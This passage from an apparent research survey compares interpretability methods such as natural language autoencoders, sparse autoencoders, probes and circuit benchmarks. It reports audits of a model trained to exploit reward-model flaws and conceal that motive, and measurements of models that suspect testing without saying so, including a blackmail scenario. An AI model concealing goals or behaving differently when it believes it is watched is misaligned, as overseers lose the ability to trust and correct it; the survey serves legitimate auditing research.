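FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − mean activation|²)

A method that always predicts the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start alone typically reached 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

An NLA is similar to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), with words in place of the sparse code. Nobody has to label the words afterwards, and a sentence can express a combination of ideas that has no entry in an SAE's dictionary. But each dictionary entry makes a definite contribution to the rebuilt activation, while no single word in a description does, because the NLA's reconstructor is a language model. NLAs also seem to lose more of the activation, leaving 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, compared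 with 6% to 17% for the public TopK SAEs described earlier. This comparison is rough because the models and layers differ.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave SAE feature directions to an NLA's verbalizer, which sometimes produced labels that matched the features' top examples. When they instead gave existing labels to the reconstructor, the resulting vectors were almost never close to the features' directions. One likely reason is that the reconstructor learned to produce whole activations, and a feature is only a small part of one.

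### What auditors found with NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because a fabricated research paper in its training data claimed that reward models score such recipes higher. An AI agent then investigated the model and tried to discover the motive behind its odd behaviours. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools.

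The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may itself have known about the fabricated paper. But that knowledge can't fully explain what it wrote, because NLAs trained at a later layer started with the same knowledge and mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. Earlier work with SAEs had also failed to find the reward-model concept at later layers. The verbalizer's output therefore seems to depend on what the activation contains.

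NLAs also helped to explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, as if the model were treating the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers then looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

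Their most widely reported result concerns models that suspect they are being tested but don't say so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions showed this suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. As expected, the rate rose when the researchers steered the model toward awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

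These checks show that the measure tracks something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion. Even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right beside these statements didn't mention it.

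### Recovering the text instead of reading the state

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion the usual objection to all such methods. An activation contains a lot of information about the nearby text, so a verbalizer could recover that text and comment on it as any other reader would. Its description would then add nothing to the transcript.

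Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that earlier benchmarks could not exclude this. The tasks asked for facts such as the currency of a country named in the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, a trained verbalizer that preceded the oracles averaged 64% across six tasks, and so did an ordinary copy of the model given the text but no activations. They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were as accurate as the verbalizer's on most tasks. When they gave the verbalizer knowledge that the target model lacked, it answered from that knowledge.

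Karvonen and colleagues replied with a test in which the text doesn't contain the answer. They fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, gave them only "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked an oracle about that person's favourite food or sport. The oracle had been trained on the original model, so its training didn't include these facts. On the open models, it was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. So oracles do read some information that is absent from the text, but not reliably.

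*Current activation oracles are hard to use* tests the opposite case, where the tokens are identical but the state should differ. Its prompts were maths problems, some complete and some missing a necessary number. The oracle received activations from neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", which occurred in the model's answers to both versions. It gave the same verdict on both in 53 of 54 cases. This would be stronger evidence against oracles if a probe had shown that those activations contain information about whether the number was missing. In another test, the researchers steered a model slightly toward talking like a pirate. The oracle detected the change while the model's text still looked normal to another language model.

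Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA's description is too short to reproduce the whole context, but it may not need to reproduce all of it to score well. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read 12 neighbouring activations, so a verbalizer could earn most of that NLA's score by quoting the end of the text. The 12-activation NLA copied runs of text averaging 11.2 consecutive tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

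Bazzani and Mossing also report the best evidence that NLA descriptions do more than repeat the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. They worded the questions in 32 ways, and with nearly every wording the model guessed better from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself.

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contains the clues. The verbalizer may have extracted them from the activation, or it may have recovered some text from the activation and learned in training to interpret text better. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving another copy of Qwen3-8B the same training with text in place of activations.

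### Private codes and invented details

The verbalizer and the reconstructor could also develop a private code, for example one in which the order of the sentences carries information that a human reader would miss. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the size of this drop did not grow during training. However, the training objective doesn't forbid a code, and in some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would eventually produce a code.

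A more immediate problem is confabulation, in which a model states false details as fluently as true ones. For one text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they concerned broad themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for themes and try to confirm important findings by other methods.

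The share of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly constant throughout training, so the reconstruction score did little to remove them, although in theory it should discourage them. Deleting a true claim did hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy, using Claude Opus 4.8 to check claims against the text and its likely continuations. Applying this reward only at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but applying it throughout made them vague. Claude ignored claims about the model's inner state, which it could not check. Readers may therefore trust an NLA trained this way because its statements about the text are accurate, even if its claims about the model are wrong.

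### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation. It doesn't show that the description is right about what the activation does. The toy network, with output 2 · ReLU(a − 1), makes the point exactly. Consider two descriptions of its hidden state (3, 3):

- "Both numbers are 3, and the first one determines the output."
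- "Both numbers are 3, and the second one determines the output."

A reconstructor can rebuild (3, 3) from either sentence, so both can get a perfect score even though the second is false. Changing a and b separately would show which sentence is right.

Some of the NLA experiments do intervene on the model's activations. For the couplet in which Claude plans to end on "rabbit", the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and also changed related words. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered Claude with the difference between the resulting vectors. Claude then used the new rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, the prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number. This result is fragile, and the researchers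 could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words identify directions that influence the output, but reply that the steering would work just as well if the description had named the right direction and been wrong about its role. In the second experiment, the direction might represent a belief about the reward or only an instruction to avoid even numbers.

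Another way to test an explanation is to check whether it helps someone predict how the model will behave after the prompt changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of surprising behaviours and measured which prompt edits changed them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the two inputs to a and b reduced this to 1 of 30.

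Claude Opus 4.8 then read transcripts and predicted which edits would change behaviour. Access to an oracle, an NLA or an SAE did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

The researchers also question whether the best-known NLA findings needed an NLA. They described four of the behaviours, including the switch to Russian, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving the causes. The models' first three guesses included the cause that the NLA had suggested at least 60% of the time.

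These results are evidence against using NLAs to explain ordinary behaviour, where the cause is in the prompt and a strong reader can find it there. They are weaker evidence about hidden motives, where the most informative concept may not appear in the text. The tools have worked best on hidden motives, though mainly in models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something.

### Reports from the model itself

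A researcher can also ask a model about its own state, but a conversation alone can't distinguish a true report from an invented one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first published in October 2025), Lindsey (2026) created states with known content by adding the direction for a concept to a model's activations, then asked whether the model noticed anything. Some models sometimes noticed and named the right concept. The best model succeeded about 20% of the time, according to *Training Introspective Behavior* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025).

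False alarms matter as much as successes, because a model that always reports an injected thought will sometimes be right. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant it was later trained to be, which suggests that this later training brings out most of the ability. Fonseca Rivera trained the ability directly, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.4% to 85%.

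In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could detect an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept that caused it. In those cases, the models tended to name a common concept instead. A model's report that something is wrong therefore deserves more trust than its report of what is wrong. Even a correct report describes a state that someone imposed on the model, and the model may detect that state only because it is abnormal.

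Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested models' knowledge of their own ordinary behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own answers, and also trained each to predict the other's answers using the same kind of data. A model with special access to its own workings should predict changes in its answers better than the other model can, but the two predicted them equally well. This doesn't contradict the injection results, because a model may detect a strong disturbance without knowing why it normally gives a particular answer.

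### From states to changes

NLAs describe one activation at a time. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. The resulting descriptions revealed the secret word for most Taboo models, but the method did worse than the best existing methods at detecting harmful fine-tuning.

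Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, proposes a natural language transcoder to describe what a group of layers does. Its verbalizer receives the change that the layers make to the residual stream,

Δ = stream after the layers − stream before them

and its reconstructor rebuilds Δ from the description. Hao tried this on all 24 layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.119 to 0.503. Hao then checked 100 descriptions for two things: whether the predicted continuation was plausible, and whether the description was right about which tokens the layers had made more or less likely. Only 20 passed both checks, and 24 failed both.

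A larger model might improve these numbers, but the method has a more basic limit. An ordinary transcoder has to imitate the step from input to output, whereas Hao's verbalizer is given the result. Two different algorithms that produce the same Δ would therefore get the same description, which would cover what changed but not how the layers changed it.

### Checking a description when nobody knows the answer

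Researchers can confirm a description by another method for a fault like the switch to Russian, where they could search the training data. Šekrst and Geld point out that this does not work where auditors need it most. Nobody can look up whether a model has a hidden goal or believes it is being tested, except in models where researchers planted the goal or belief themselves. An NLA's accuracy about the text is a poor guide to its accuracy about the model, because the two kinds of claims may be wrong at different rates.

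A better test would use pairs of models that write exactly the same text for different reasons. For example, researchers could train one model to refuse blackmail because a rule forbids it, and another because it suspects it is being tested. They would first confirm the difference by varying the rule or the signs of testing and checking that only the expected model changes its behaviour. A verbalizer trained on the original model would then describe activations from both models on identical transcripts, and a judge would use the descriptions to identify which model was which. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge could reveal the difference, because the transcripts are identical and the verbalizer was never trained on either reason.

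The test should also include descriptions altered to give the wrong reason without lowering the reconstruction score. If the judge finds the original and altered descriptions equally convincing, only their predictions about new prompts can distinguish them.

Descriptions that are accurate for planted reasons might not be accurate for natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave unusual content in a model's activations, which makes the planted behaviour easier to read. To test this, researchers would need to mix the planted reason into increasing amounts of ordinary training and measure how quickly the descriptions get worse. If the descriptions stayed accurate as the planted traces faded, there would be some reason to trust descriptions of states that nobody planted. If accuracy collapsed, a description that mentions no hidden motive would be almost no evidence that the model lacks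 one.

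## How the methods compare on the same tasks

Most of the results so far come from separate studies, each with its own model, data and measure of success. If a steering vector works well in one study and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) works badly in another, the second task may have been harder. Since 2025, several groups have run many methods on the same tasks. Simple supervised methods have done best in most of these comparisons, but the rankings depend heavily on what each test gives the methods in advance.

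### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each model. It took the concepts from published labels of SAE features and gave the supervised methods 144 labelled examples per concept.

In the detection test, each method scores new passages for the concept. The table gives the average AUROC, which is the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it. In the steering test, the model responds to an ordinary instruction while the method pushes it toward the concept. A language model then gives the response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

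| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (maximum = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
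| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, as the difference between filters and patterns would suggest. The SAE's poor detection score came largely from the labels on its features. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a feature instead, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, though steering did not improve. Word counts scored almost as well without using the model's activations. A high detection score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept.

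Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) partly overturned the steering result in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched SAE features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags users put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, these features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but still not as well as prompting. Randomly chosen features with their old labels again scored poorly.

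AxBench measures how well a feature steers toward the concept on its published label. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had already found a well-matched feature. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will contain a good feature for every concept a researcher needs. They also write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so the use of a single strength probably doesn't explain the improvement.

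Jørgensen and Hansen found that features chosen only by their match with a tag steered nearly as well as features they had also screened for effects on the output. Guo and colleagues found that correlation is a poor guide to a feature's effect. Both results can hold because the studies measured different effects. Jørgensen and Hansen set features to high values and checked whether the text turned to a topic, while Guo and colleagues removed features and measured the change in specific answers. Setting a feature high could easily turn the text to a topic even if removing that feature has little effect on specific answers.

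### Probes built from sparse features

SAE features might help a probe when labels are scarce or unreliable, because the probe would only have to choose among a few meaningful features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no datasets and Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they found the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on the top 16 or 128. They compared these SAE probes with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

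They then simulated a researcher who picks whichever classifier does best on validation data, first without SAE probes and then with them. With plenty of training data, the researcher picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them did not improve the average score when training data were scarce or one class was rare. SAE probes also did worse on average than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts.

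On one dataset, a probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" and then tested on altered text. The eight features that differed most between the classes included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the altered text by 0.024, so some of the other features reflected accidental patterns in the training data.

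In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on prompts that included some jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's refusals, and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples. Probes on about 20 features could, but they generalised worse than the linear probe, although the team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

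The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations. Their AUROC was about 0.001 lower than that of probes on the original activations on the training data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. The reconstruction error therefore contained information that mattered mainly for generalisation. After these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. By December 2025, it was recommending in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers try simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and design new ones only after those had failed.

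Researchers at Anthropic were still using SAE features as probes in 2026. That is consistent with these results, because an SAE gives researchers thousands of ready-made detectors when they don't yet know which probe to train.

### Good reconstruction, poor recovery

Developers had usually judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity. In 2025, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues introduced SAEBench, which covers eight measures, including probing, absorption and the removal of unwanted knowledge from a model. They applied it to more than 200 SAEs and found that better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on the more practical tests. For example, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes, reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but separated concepts better. Smith and colleagues, who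 were otherwise pessimistic about SAEs, considered this design promising.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* confirmed the problem in 2026 with synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. This can happen when a few features account for most of the variance. For example, if 10 of 100 features account for 70% of the variance, a dictionary of only those 10 will explain that 70% but miss 90% of the features. The missed features could include a rare one, such as a feature for a dangerous intention.

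### Locating circuits and variables

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods find circuits and causal variables. In the circuit track, each method scores every connection in a model. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1% of connections, the top 0.2%, and so on, replaces the rest with their values from a counterfactual input, and computes

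f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(model) − m(empty circuit))

where m is the logit difference between two answers. A circuit with f = 1 matches the full model on average. Averaging the distance between f and 1 over all sizes gives a single error that does not depend on where a researcher sets the cutoff. The table shows this error for the name-completion task IOI.

| How the method scores connections | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
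|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Similarity between a component's output and a later one's input | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

In Qwen, activation patching did much worse than the gradient methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for activation patching because it is slow. They also point out that it measures the effect of each connection separately, while the benchmark removes many connections together. Because of self-repair, the combined effect can differ from what the separate effects would suggest.

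A second score in the benchmark averages f itself, so a circuit scores higher if it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. In an open competition later in 2025, different methods won on the two scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several methods' scores produced the circuits that most favoured the right answer. An entry that discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples came closest to the full model's behaviour on many tasks. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama, its error was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

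The circuit track measures only whether a method found the right parts, not whether anyone can explain what those parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026) introduced a benchmark for explanations of circuits, built on models trained to contain known circuits.

The other track tests methods for finding a variable by swapping its value between inputs. For example, a proposed algorithm for addition carries a 1 when computing 17 + 25. Swapping in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace to swap, did best overall. When the variable was the position of the correct option in school science questions, DAS swaps in Llama gave the predicted answer 74% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 69% for selected entries of the raw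 activation and 55% for selected SAE features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features were no better than "neurons", their term for raw activation entries, not MLP units.

Missing labels can't explain this result for SAEs, because the benchmark used the proposed algorithm to help select features for every method. However, DAS could also build new directions for the variable, while the SAE's directions were already fixed. No method did well on the carry. DAS reached 54% in Llama, which may mean the model adds in some other way.

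In the 2025 competition, two versions of DAS that add nonlinear steps during training raised accuracy on the city's-country variable in Llama from 58% to 70%. The version that entrants tried on the carry variable scored 53%, no better than DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear map may itself learn to compute the variable, the problem that Sutter and colleagues had demonstrated.

### One phenomenon, several methods

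Case studies can show disagreements between methods that a ranking hides. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) studied four relations between words in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Linear probes at Llama's best layer identified 98% of opposites ("happy" and "sad"), 84% of pairs with a more specific second word ("dog" and "beagle"), 75% of pairs with a more general one ("dog" and "animal") and 74% of synonyms.

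Diera and Scherp then added or removed the SAE features with the largest weights in a probe. The methods agreed on opposites, which were easy to detect and responded to the features, and on synonyms, which were the hardest to detect and responded least. They disagreed on the two relations in between. The probes detected the "more general" relation less accurately than the "more specific" one, yet removing features suppressed the "more general" relation less. Diera and Scherp suggest that Llama stores this relation redundantly. A probe's accuracy therefore did not show how concentrated the information was.

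Some of the agreement is built into the design, because Diera and Scherp selected features that the probe relied on and then measured how those features affected the probe's output, not Llama's. As they acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show that Llama uses these features to predict text.

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, measured outputs but did not use sparse features. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to choose "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam". Replacing "so" with "yet" reverses the answer. SHAP attributions showed that the influence of "so" and "yet" depended on the verb. Guided by these results, they patched activations at the "so" or "yet" token and at the last token. In Llama, patching attention outputs affected its choice in early to middle layers at "so" or "yet", and in later middle layers at the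 last token. Patching MLP outputs had little effect at either position.

Logit attribution gave a different list of layers. Attention in layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to favour "unable" whichever answer was right, and layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly favoured "able". Attribution detects such constant preferences because it measures what each layer contributes to the answer, but patching can easily miss them because it traces only the differences between the "so" and "yet" sentences that change the answer.

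### What it means to use equal strength

Comparisons between interventions also depend on how strongly researchers apply each one. Suppose vector A moves an output twice as far as vector B at the same length, but disturbs unrelated predictions four times as much. If both effects grow in proportion to length, A must be a quarter as long as B to cause the same disturbance, and it then moves the output only half as far.

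*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much the choice of feature strengths matters even within one SAE. Different procedures can assign different strengths to the same features while reconstructing the activation equally well. The researchers compared strengths from the SAE's own encoder with strengths from a least-squares fit. They used each set to transfer a small group of features between sentences with singular and plural subjects, then checked whether the model changed its preference between "is" and "are".

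On 304 new inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's version changed the preference in 175 cases. The fitted version, scaled to the same total length, changed it in 164 of those cases and one other. When scaled instead to change the model's overall predictions by the same amount, the fitted version agreed with the encoder's version in every case. But on 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", equalising the length separately at each token gave the closest match.

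No single rule made the comparison fair. Matching predictions also uses the outputs being compared, including the two answers, so it partly forces them to agree. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat it as a diagnostic. They compared versions of one SAE's features, whereas a benchmark may compare a probe, a mean difference and an SAE feature that point in quite different directions. Anyone who ranks these methods should at least report which quantity they held equal and whether another reasonable choice would reverse the order.

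### Finding concepts nobody has named

The main defence of SAEs is that they can reveal concepts nobody was looking for, whereas these tests use concepts chosen in advance.

While preparing their comparison, Smith and colleagues noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones suspiciously well, and realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. The SAE therefore helped improve the data for the linear probe, which outperformed it.

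Simpler methods can find such flaws too. Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns in datasets by looking at which ordinary texts an existing linear probe scored highest. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising gains from SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard on a baseline.

The line-break study offers better evidence for discovery, because the crosscoder revealed quantities that probes and patching had not, but it is a single success without a controlled comparison. In a fair test, two groups would search without knowing what there was to find, one using an SAE and the other using an equally well-developed alternative, such as semantic search or a language model reading transcripts.

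### Planted answers and natural ones

Such a test needs a model for which the answer is known, so researchers usually plant the answer themselves. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, but didn't tell them its objective. Three teams discovered it using SAEs, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed. Semantic search of the training data was also a strong baseline, so the exercise doesn't show that finding the objective required an SAE.

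Planted circuits allow more exact scores. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit for IOI and measured how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the rest. The results differed from those on GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching with integrated gradients and the method based on similarity both scored 0.71 on the planted circuit, though their errors in GPT-2 were 0.03 and 0.42. Activation patching, which had the smallest error in GPT-2, scored 0.28, lower than the 0.44 for random scores.

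Given this mismatch, we can't assume that a method that scores well on planted circuits will also score well on natural ones. But the mismatch doesn't prove that success on planted circuits fails to carry over, because the measures differed as well as the models. GPT-2 has no agreed list of correct connections, so Mueller and colleagues could only compare the circuit's behaviour with the model's.

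Planted behaviour should also be easier to find for reasons besides the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves. The person who plants a behaviour can usually put it into words, while one that develops during ordinary training may have no short description. It may also depend on many weak influences and have backups, as the natural IOI circuit does.

No benchmark yet provides an agreed answer for a large, naturally trained model. An answer obtained with an interpretability method would favour that method, but researchers could instead establish causes from the training data, without looking inside the model. They would collect odd behaviours that arose by accident, identify the documents suspected of causing each one, and retrain the model without those documents. If the behaviour disappeared, and removing similar documents had no such effect, they would know that the suspected documents were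 one of its causes. Claude's unprompted switch to Russian would be a natural candidate, since researchers have already found suspicious training examples.

Auditors who knew none of this would then look for the cause with each method, using equal time and computing power. Finding a cause in the data would not reveal the mechanism, so they should also have to predict the results of new interventions on the model, including several changes made at once. Running the same methods on planted versions of the behaviours would show whether the methods rank in the same order. If they did across many behaviours, developers could use planted tests, which need far fewer resources, with some confidence. Otherwise, the methods' existing high scores on planted behaviours would be poor evidence of how well they work on the models people use.

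## How much of a model needs to be explained

An auditor who traced Claude's switch to Russian to particular training examples would have explained one behaviour, but could still know almost nothing about the rest of the model. That is enough for some purposes, but researchers disagree about which ones, even when they accept most of the same experiments. This disagreement now affects what the largest interpretability teams work on.

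### One answer, one behaviour or a whole model

An explanation of one answer covers a single input. For example, the attribution graph for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas covers only that prompt. An explanation of a behaviour covers a family of inputs, such as all sentences in which John gives something to Mary. An explanation of a whole model would have to cover every input the model could receive.

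Small explanations sometimes add up to a complete one. In the toy network, the output is 0 when a is at most 1 and 2a − 2 otherwise, which covers every input. But each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 100 of them has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, each with its own linear formula. A list of all the formulas would be accurate but far longer than the list of weights. A useful explanation of a whole model therefore needs regularities that hold across many of these combinations, and explaining single prompts successfully doesn't guarantee that such regularities exist.

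### Loss recovered and lost compute

The usual score for how much of a model an explanation captures is loss recovered. Researchers replace part of the model with their explanation of it, for instance by swapping the activations at one layer for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and measure the loss on ordinary text. They then measure the loss again with the same part ablated:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_explained) / (L_ablated − L_model)

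Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 nats per token, and it rises to 2.1 when the explanation replaces part of the model and to 7.0 when that part is ablated. The explanation then recovers (7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 98% of the loss.

This score is high partly because the ablation is so destructive. If a gentler ablation raised the loss only to 3.0, the same explanation would recover 90%. The average can also hide damage to rare tokens, since a rise of 0.1 could come entirely from a 10-nat increase on one token in 100.

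Developers also spend enormous amounts of computing power to lower the loss by 0.1. Suppose a model's loss depends on its training compute as follows, where C is the compute as a share of what the developer actually used:

loss = 1.7 + 0.3 · C^(−0.15)

The floor of 1.7 and the exponent are close to values that DeepMind researchers fitted to real models in 2022. With C = 1, the loss is 2.0. A loss of 2.1 corresponds to C = 0.75^(1/0.15), or about 0.15. The explanation that recovers 98% of the loss therefore leaves a model only as good as one trained with about 15% of the compute.

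Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this compute-equivalent measure for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024. They trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations, then replaced those activations with the SAE's reconstructions as the model ran. With this change, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

The same conversion can be applied to newer results. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of a model's expert neurons, the loss rose by 2.9%. If that model had a loss of 2.0 and followed the curve above, the rise would be equivalent to losing about 69% of its training compute, even before any neurons were replaced with descriptions. The conversion is rough because it depends heavily on the curve. A damaged model also may not lack the same skills as a smaller one, since a poor reconstruction might preserve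 a skill that only large models have but damage a simpler one.

Neither measure tests whether anyone understands the replacement. An exact copy of a layer would recover all of the loss and explain nothing.

### A standard for full understanding

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has proposed a much stricter standard. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, treats an explanation of a model as an estimate of its accuracy derived from the weights, without running the model on examples. ARC scores the estimate by counting surprise in bits. A check that could equally have gone either way adds one bit, as does each halving of the probability that two numbers would agree so closely by chance. Any part of the model's accuracy that the explanation doesn't account for adds more bits. ARC calls a model fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation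 that training used to select it.

The smallest model that ARC walks through has ten parameters. It reads two numbers and picks the second-largest, which is to say the smaller one, with about one error in 13,000. Its output is linear within each of six regions of the input plane. ARC's explanation has three costs:

- 14 bits to check the signs of all ten parameters and whether each of four weights is larger than 1
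- 4 bits to check which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions
- 22 bits because the two coefficients agree to within one part in 2,048 in each of the other two regions

Training plausibly needed all 40 bits to make those coefficients match, so ARC considers the model fully understood. The calculation also gives the error rate in a handful of operations, whereas estimating it by testing would take tens of thousands of samples.

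ARC believes it more or less understands a model with 32 parameters, but not one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out that five of the larger model's sixteen neurons keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving one number out. It used that idea to build a still larger network by hand that reached 99%, but it could not derive the trained network's accuracy from its weights.

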